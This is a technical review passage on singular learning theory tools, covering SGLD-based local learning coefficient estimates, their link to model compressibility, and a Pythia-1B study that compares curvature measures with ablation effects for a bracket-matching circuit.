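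Hitchcock and Hoogland tested one attention head in a four-layer transformer without MLPs. They estimated its coefficient throughout training with step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, which include the 0.001 Wang and colleagues used for their two-layer model. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves across these step sizes, but plain SGLD did not. When the step was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed outright, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number. The test shows that RMSProp-SGLD is more stable, but it can't show whether either method would rank heads correctly, because it covered only one head and the correct coefficient was unknown. RMSProp-SGLD is also designed to sample from the same local posterior as plain SGLD, so its users still have to choose β and γ.

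Theory offers little help because proofs that SGLD converges generally require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N is greater than 1. Far from the minimum, each gradient step can then overshoot by more than the last. The chains still give useful local estimates in practice, but Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the reason as an open problem. A central part of that problem is determining which region of weight space a chain explores.

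### Compressing models of up to 6.9 billion parameters

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for a way to check coefficient estimates without knowing the true coefficient. They took checkpoints throughout training from Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how far each could be compressed before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Their methods included quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorisation, which replaces a matrix with a product of smaller ones.

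A theorem about message length connects the two quantities. Suppose a sender and a receiver both know a network's architecture, and the sender transmits a description of a trained network, followed by n examples in a code based on that network's predictions. A more precise description takes longer to send but shortens the encoded examples, and the total is shortest when the description has a tolerance t of about 1/n. A solution that occupies a larger volume of weight space at that tolerance needs a shorter description. Since the volume shrinks as t^λ, the description's length is about λ log n.

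Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code of this kind exceeds the shortest possible average length by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The earlier example with ten weights, two of them unused, had λ = 4. With a million examples, the main term is about 80 bits, compared with 100 bits if all ten weights were in use. The proof assumes independent examples and a network that can represent the true distribution exactly, which a language model trained on real text does not satisfy.

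In the experiments, models with higher estimated LLCs tended to be harder to compress. For quantisation, the LLC and the number of bits were linearly related over much of training. Urdshals and colleagues treat this as an independent check on LLC estimates at a scale where the true values are unknown. Compressibility is measured separately from the LLC, but four of the five researchers had also worked on earlier LLC studies.

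The result is better evidence that the estimates measure sensitivity to weight changes than that they count degenerate directions. Rounding weights to a grid with spacing s is similar to adding noise with variance s²/12. For a quadratic loss, this raises the loss by about s²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. A network with a larger sum therefore needs a finer grid and more bits, so some agreement with LLC estimates would be likely even if those estimates reflected only curvature.

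Each measurement in the published comparison covers a whole model at one checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't localise anything. The same idea could be applied to components by quantising one head while leaving the other weights at full precision. If the heads most sensitive to rounding also had the highest coefficients, that would be a useful check on the ordering of heads in a model too large for the correct ordering to be known.

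### Sampling in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues tested how far SGLD moves the weights of a billion-parameter model. They considered the model's predictions preserved if they stayed within limits that included an average KL divergence of at most 0.02 from the original predictions. They tested four attention heads and one MLP from the bracket circuit they were studying, as well as the full model, each at four checkpoints. They ran two chains in each of these 24 cases.

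| Settings | Median distance moved, in typical weight sizes | Closing-bracket loss of the full model (1.38 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Main sweep, γ from 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 10.56 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, step size 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, step size 0.0001 | 6.88 | 3.42 |
| γ = 1,000,000, step size 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 1.41 |

In the main sweep, the random noise in each step was about 100,000 times larger than the loss gradient term, and the weights moved by several times their typical size. The full model ended up predicting little better than a uniform guess over its 50,304 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.83.

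Chains that damage a network this badly can produce a misleading curve. If every chain ends at roughly the same high loss, the estimate is nβ times the gap between that loss and the checkpoint's own loss, so it rises during training simply because the checkpoint's loss falls. Across all 154 checkpoints, the full model's estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's loss. This explanation fit the estimates much less well after step 2,000, when the loss was changing less.

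The main sweep pulled the weights only very weakly toward their starting values, so Ji and colleagues tried the reference software's settings, with γ = 100. Still no chain stayed within the limits. Longer runs would not have helped, because at γ = 100 an unconstrained weight eventually moves further than it did in these 160 steps. With the smaller step size, the chains in effect trained the network further on the bracket task. The loss fell below its starting value, and nearly all the estimates were negative. The KL loss described earlier would rule out negative estimates, but it would not by itself keep the weights near their starting values.

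A strong enough pull does keep the draws close to the trained weights, but Ji and colleagues calculate that limiting the weights' movement to a twentieth of their typical size takes a γ of about 700,000. The loss then has a negligible effect, and the draws are almost the same as they would be with no data, so only the prior is left, as they put it. The estimate still measures how much random changes of a fixed size raise the loss, but by the quadratic formula this is just a sum of curvatures.

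In principle, a larger nβ could make the estimate count directions again. With γ at 700,000, moving the boundary between the two regimes back to a curvature of 6.7 would require an nβ of about 105,000. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues measured seven components over a wide range of temperatures, using a more careful sampler with a rejection step. For each setting they sampled both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation, and both chains passed a basic convergence check in 405 of 630 cases. The failures were concentrated at the highest inverse temperatures, where the estimate should begin to count directions, and among MLPs when the weights could move furthest.

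The method's developers had already warned that the settings matter, calling LLC estimation "more of an art than a science" in the documentation for Timaeus' *DevInterp* (2024), the software library for these measurements. Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *DevInterp*, version 2.0, warn that all sampling is sensitive to its settings and refer users to a tuning guide. The new version can restrict sampling to a single head in more than 85 types of model, so many more users now have to choose these settings. Its introductory example uses a step size of 0.001, an nβ of 30 and four chains of 200 draws, the same values that Wang and colleagues used for their two-layer model. These warnings predate the Pythia-1B results, since Ji and colleagues used version 2.0 in their tests.

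The Pythia-1B results do not show that the 2024 curves were wrong. The two-layer model had different weights and a much stronger pull than the main sweep, and the ablation tests supported several of Wang and colleagues' conclusions. But the 2024 settings would not be safe to reuse in Pythia-1B, where a γ of 200 would let an unconstrained weight drift to about three times its typical size. A study of heads at this scale therefore needs to report how far its draws moved and whether the predictions survived. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem for the quadratic part of the estimate by computing the curvatures directly and putting them into the formula, without sampling the posterior.

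## November 2026: component geometry tested against a known circuit

In the two-layer model of Wang and colleagues, ablation had shown roughly what each head did, so the coefficient curves could be checked against known roles. Ji and colleagues, none of whom worked on the LLC studies described earlier, were the first to do this in a large language model, Pythia-1B. They used only interventions to find the components that match brackets. They then measured the loss around all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints and compared the two sets of results.

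They wanted to know whether ranking the components by geometry gives the same order as ranking them by ablation at one checkpoint, and whether the two measures change at the same times during training. The second comparison matters more for finding where an ability develops.

### Finding the circuit

The model reads a string of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] ), after the word "Brackets:". When the next token is a closing bracket, it must match the most recent bracket that is still open. A short program can find the correct closing bracket with a stack, a list that gains an entry at every opening bracket and loses its last entry at every closing one. The correct bracket is always the partner of the last entry. Since the program's state is known at every position, researchers can look for the same information inside the network.

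With four types of bracket, Pythia-1B predicts the correct closing bracket 59.5 percent of the time at the end of training. This understates its skill, because an opening bracket would also be legal at 89 percent of the scored positions, and 77 percent of the errors are opening brackets. Among the four closing brackets, the model ranks the right one first 86 percent of the time. Ji and colleagues therefore also measured what they call the contrast, which is the model's raw score for the correct closing bracket minus its raw score for a randomly chosen wrong one.

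They ablated each component in turn. They also started from an ablated network and restored components one at a time until 80 percent of the contrast had returned. Then they used attention patterns, path patching and similar tests to propose a role for each of 26 components.

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | the MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | the MLPs of layers 1 to 5; heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 |
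| Read the type of the last open bracket | heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 |
| Choose the matching closing bracket | the MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | the MLPs of layers 13 to 15 |

To test this account, the researchers fitted 24 directions in the residual stream that record which stack positions are filled and with which type of bracket. On 384 new strings, they removed those directions from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing 24 random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

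Three directions distinguish the four closing brackets from one another. In a second test, removing these directions from 15 components that write them reduced accuracy to 39.3 percent. Accuracy was at least 60.4 percent when random directions were removed instead.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends controls like these. It argues that ablating one head supports a causal claim only if the effect exceeds that of matched controls, on data not used to choose the head. It also warns that a common implementation zeroes the attention output after the heads have been mixed. Ji and colleagues avoid that error by zeroing only the chosen head's part of the output matrix.

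It is less certain which components belong to the circuit than that the circuit exists. Only four of the 11 heads in the second test are among the 26 components. The other seven also write the answer but are among the remaining 118. The list of 26 is also fixed, although components' roles changed during training. In a version of the task with two bracket types, ablating head 7:4 lowered the contrast by 0.28 at step 1,000 but raised it by 0.24 at step 32,000. Ablating head 7:2 made almost no difference at step 1,000 but lowered the contrast by 0.22 at the end.

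### Four measurements

SGLD moved the weights so far that it ruined the model's predictions, so Ji and colleagues used small random displacements for most of the study. They moved one component's weights at a time, by distances relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. They then checked whether the loss, accuracy and predictions had stayed nearly the same. With displacements of 2.5 percent of the typical weight, every draw passed these checks in 99.96 percent of the cases in their main panel of 33 components. At 20 percent, every draw passed in about half of the cases.

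The loss here is the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions on the bracket task. If r is the relative size of the displacement, the average loss is

average KL = A r² + B r⁴ + smaller terms

The odd powers of r cancel because a displacement and its opposite are equally likely. The two coefficients and two other quantities give four measurements of each component.

| Measurement | Definition |
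|---|---|
| Fisher trace, A | half the sum of the curvatures over all the component's directions |
| Quartic coefficient, B | how much faster the loss rises than the parabola A r² (negative if slower) |
| Gain Fisher | the curvature of the loss as the component's whole output is scaled up or down |
| Count | the quadratic formula for the LLC estimate, at a setting where a direction adds nearly ½ if its curvature is well above one millionth |

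Calculating A and B requires only the displaced networks and some exact derivatives. The count requires the whole range of curvatures, which come from the Fisher information matrix. One head has about 2.1 million weights, so its matrix would have more than 4 trillion entries. The researchers instead repeatedly multiplied four random vectors by the matrix and estimated the distribution of curvatures from the results. At the final checkpoint, the counts from the four vectors typically differed by only about 1.4 percent.

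For the comparison, they measured each ablation by the KL divergence it caused rather than the accuracy lost, because a component can matter to the predictions and still lower accuracy. For example, the last three MLPs write evidence against the correct bracket, and removing the answer directions from any one of them raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

### Ranking components at the final checkpoint

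At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated every component's LLC with a sampler that has a rejection step and stays close to the trained weights. The rank correlation between these estimates and the ablation effects was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.51 among the 128 heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs, so the overall figure doesn't just reflect a difference between the two types.

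The agreement is moderate and is mostly evidence about curvature, because at these settings the LLC estimates rank the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace does, with a correlation of 0.997. The result therefore doesn't show that counting degenerate directions, the distinctive idea behind the LLC, helps to identify important components.

### Changes during training

Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. To reduce this effect, the researchers correlated the changes between neighbouring checkpoints. They also adjusted for changes in the model's loss and in the size of the weights, and for the training step. The table gives the median correlation between changes in each measurement and changes in the ablation effect. The figures for every measurement except the Fisher trace are also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

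| Measurement | All 144 | Circuit (26) | Other (118) | Model-wide median effect | Another component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | not given | not given |

The first three numeric columns compare each component's geometry with the effect of ablating it. The Fisher trace looks promising there because the correlation is positive for 97 percent of components and the main panel gave the same median, 0.55, on a second set of bracket strings.

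But a component's Fisher trace follows the whole model's median ablation effect as closely as it follows the component's own, so it mostly reflects a trend that all the components share. From a jump in one head's trace, a researcher could infer roughly when the network changed, but would have little evidence that this head was responsible.

The median over 144 components is a hard baseline to beat because it varies more smoothly than any single trajectory, but a component's trace also contains some information about that component. The trace's correlation with a randomly chosen component's effect is only 0.26, and for 82 percent of components the trace follows their own effect better than a typical other component's.

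The choice of units also affects how the trace appears to change over training. When Ji and colleagues scaled each displacement by the typical weight at the final checkpoint, the trace of head 14:1 was almost the same at the start of training (0.048) as at the end (0.050). When they used the typical weight at the current checkpoint instead, it rose fiftyfold, from 0.001 to 0.050.

### Whose weights changed?

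A component's coefficient can change because of training elsewhere in the network, as in the earlier example of the loss u²v². Ji and colleagues measured how often this happens to the Fisher trace. They took pairs of checkpoints, usually about 6,000 steps apart, and divided the weights into three groups: the component's own, those that supply its input, and the rest, which are mostly in later layers. They built all eight networks that take each group from either the earlier or the later checkpoint. They then assigned each group a share of the change in the trace by averaging the effect of swapping it over every order in which the three groups could be swapped.

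The component's own weights accounted for 21 percent of the change, the weights before it for 35 percent and the remaining weights for 44 percent. For a typical component, the rise in the trace after step 8,000 came entirely from changes to its input. Changes to its own weights alone would have lowered the trace.

This is direct evidence against reading a component's curve as a record of learning inside that component. The mixed networks are somewhat artificial, since their parts did not train together and the loss changed by up to 0.2, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the experiment covered 33 components and 27 pairs of checkpoints, and the error would have to be very large for the component's own weights to be the main cause.

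### How close the gain Fisher is to ablation

The gain Fisher is specific to each component. It correlates at 0.97 with the component's own ablation effect and at only 0.12 with the model-wide median. After adjustment for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no association with ablation (0.07).

Much of this success follows from the definition. Multiply a component's output by 1 + g, and write F for the gain Fisher. For small g,

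KL ≈ ½ g² F

Zero-ablation is the case g = −1, so the gain Fisher predicts an effect of about ½F. Both measure the effect of shrinking a component's output, the gain Fisher for very small reductions and ablation for complete removal. They should therefore agree when the reduction is small, and when Ji and colleagues reduced each output by 5 percent, the correlation was 1.00. The figure of 0.97 shows that the quadratic approximation usually gives the right order of effects even for complete removal. It is not independent evidence that the loss landscape reveals a component's role.

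The approximation is also worst for the components of greatest interest. For those in the circuit, the correlation with ablation falls to 0.80.

In the earlier example of a model whose output is sθ, the exact coefficient is ½ for every positive s, but the gain Fisher is s², twice the effect of removing the weight. The gain Fisher therefore measures the size of the effect, which the LLC leaves out. It does this along a single direction in the component's weights, the same one ablation uses, whereas the Fisher trace averages over about two million directions in a head.

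Ji and colleagues see an advantage in the gain Fisher because, unlike ablation, it needs no value to replace the output with. That seems too generous, because shrinking an output towards zero still uses zero as the reference point, and shrinking it towards its average would measure a different direction.

### Why the count misses a growing component

The count is the measurement closest to the exact LLC. It is specific to individual components, but it works much better outside the circuit (0.47) than inside it (0.09). The same gap appears among heads alone and among MLPs alone.

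Ji and colleagues explain that a component in the circuit grows stronger along directions that the data already constrain. For example, if a head has 100 directions, each with a curvature of 0.001, and later layers become twice as sensitive to its output, each curvature rises fourfold to 0.004.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace (half the sum) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Effect of a small ablation | 1 | 4 |
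| Count | 49.95 | 49.99 |

The head now matters four times as much by this measure, but the count has hardly changed because almost every direction was already contributing its maximum of ½. Exact learning coefficients are also unaffected by steepness. If this explanation is right, the LLC could show when a component first becomes constrained but would not reflect most of its later growth, even with perfect estimates.

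The evidence for the explanation is indirect. The researchers estimated how many curvatures there are of each size, which doesn't show whether the same directions stay constrained from one checkpoint to the next. The 0.09 figure is also adjusted for the Fisher trace, which already reflects growth in steepness, so it shows only that the count adds little to the trace for these components. The contrast also depends on how large a curvature must be for its direction to count. With a threshold of about a thousandth, the figures were 0.08 inside the circuit and 0.12 outside.

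### What lies beyond curvature

The LLC can reveal more than curvature only through the part of the loss that a parabola doesn't capture. That part is tiny close to the trained weights. The average loss typically differed from the parabola by 0.04 percent for displacements of 2.5 percent, and by 2.5 percent for displacements of 20 percent.

The quartic coefficient did not follow a component's ablation effect, but it had a correlation of 0.50 with the estimates from the SGLD runs that had left the region of preserved predictions. The Fisher trace and the gain Fisher had correlations close to zero with those estimates. The quartic coefficients of different components also rose and fell almost together, with a median correlation of 0.93. Ji and colleagues conclude that these SGLD estimates reflected a trend shared across the model that does not indicate any component's role.

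One result favours the SGLD estimates. The researchers fitted a probe, a linear formula that uses the residual stream to predict the distance to the last open bracket. The network learns to represent this distance during training, and the SGLD estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the probe's accuracy, higher than any of the four local measurements. But for changes between neighbouring checkpoints the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates shared a slow trend with the new representation but didn't show when it improved.

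### Eight heads that share a job

The eight heads of layer 0 are a good test of whether geometry can detect redundancy, because ablation shows that they become redundant and then less so. The table compares the effect of ablating all eight together with the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. The last column shows how far the LLC estimate for the group falls below the sum of the separate estimates.

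| Training step | Contrast lost, all eight ablated | Sum of eight single ablations | Shortfall of the joint LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.7% |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 2.1% |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 5.8% |

At step 32,000, removing any one of these heads did little harm on average, but removing all eight eliminated most of the network's contrast of 3.55. By the end of training, the effects of removing each head alone added up to nearly the effect of removing all eight together, although the network's overall contrast was about the same.

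Ji and colleagues report that the final shortfall of 5.8 percent agrees with their inequality for quadratic losses, and it is well outside the sampling error. But the shortfall is largest when ablation shows the least redundancy, and at the two earlier checkpoints it is hard to distinguish from zero. It would therefore have been a poor indicator of when the heads were redundant.

Much of this comes from the settings, which hold the draws so close to the trained weights that they show little of the redundancy, as with the loss (u + v)² earlier. The draws show more of it as the curvatures grow. The sum of the separate estimates also more than doubled between steps 32,000 and 143,000, which would have widened the gap even if the heads' relationship had stayed the same.

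Over the whole of training, changes in the summed Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of ablating heads one at a time, and at 0.03 with changes in the effect of ablating them together. Comparing these figures overstates the difference, because the first measures ablation effects by KL divergence and the second by the bracket contrast. When both use the bracket contrast, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The general conclusion still holds, because a sum of separate traces contains no information about how the heads interact.

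### Measuring pairs directly

Ji and colleagues also looked for interactions by scaling the outputs of two components at once. They chose 43 pairs from the circuit, 28 of them among the layer 0 heads, and 43 control pairs matched by component type and separation between layers.

Suppose the two outputs are scaled by 1 + a and 1 + b, and the network's raw scores change by

ax + by + κabz

where x, y and z are different patterns of change across the possible next tokens. Each component produces its own pattern, x or y. The pattern z appears only when both outputs change, and κ says how strongly. In an example that the researchers solve exactly, the curvatures and the learning coefficient are the same for every value of κ, so neither can reveal the interaction. They therefore measured the squared size of the part of the joint response that neither component could produce alone, which is κ² in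 the example. They call it the interaction curvature.

They compared it with the part of the joint ablation effect that the two single effects do not explain. Some of that remainder arises because KL divergence is not additive, so they subtracted the amount expected in a network without the abz term.

After adjusting for the curvatures, the loss and the training step, the median correlation across training was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 for circuit pairs on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The result is repeatable, and it stayed positive when the researchers left out all the pairs involving any one component. But the correlation is weak, particularly for a measure that, like the gain Fisher, starts along the same path as the ablation it predicts. An unguided search would also have to cover all 10,296 pairs of the 144 components.

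### Brackets in natural text

The correlation between LLC estimates and ablation effects at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16 when Ji and colleagues used brackets in natural text. Among heads alone, it was −0.18.

The natural sample was small, with 177 closing brackets compared with 5,493 in the synthetic sample. The researchers had also identified the circuit using only synthetic strings, where the task depends less on some components. Replacing the layer 0 heads' outputs with their averages at each position reduced the contrast by 4 percent on synthetic strings and 13 percent in natural text, so the heads' contribution depends more on the specific input in natural text.

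The choice of units accounts for part of the fall. Switching to equal displacements in the raw weights raised the correlation for natural text to 0.56, after the same change had raised the synthetic correlation to 0.86. A component's average sensitivity over all its weights also may not match its sensitivity along the one direction that ablation tests. This seems a more likely cause than the size of the ablation, because reducing each output by only 1 percent gave a correlation of 0.19 in natural text, about the same as removing the output.

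The study covers one training run of one model on one simple task, and no other group appears to have published a reply or replication yet. Repeating it on a task drawn from natural text would be especially informative. One candidate is the choice between "is" and "are", which Yao and colleagues tracked across the same model's checkpoints. Interventions have already shown which heads carry that signal and when it moved from one head to another.
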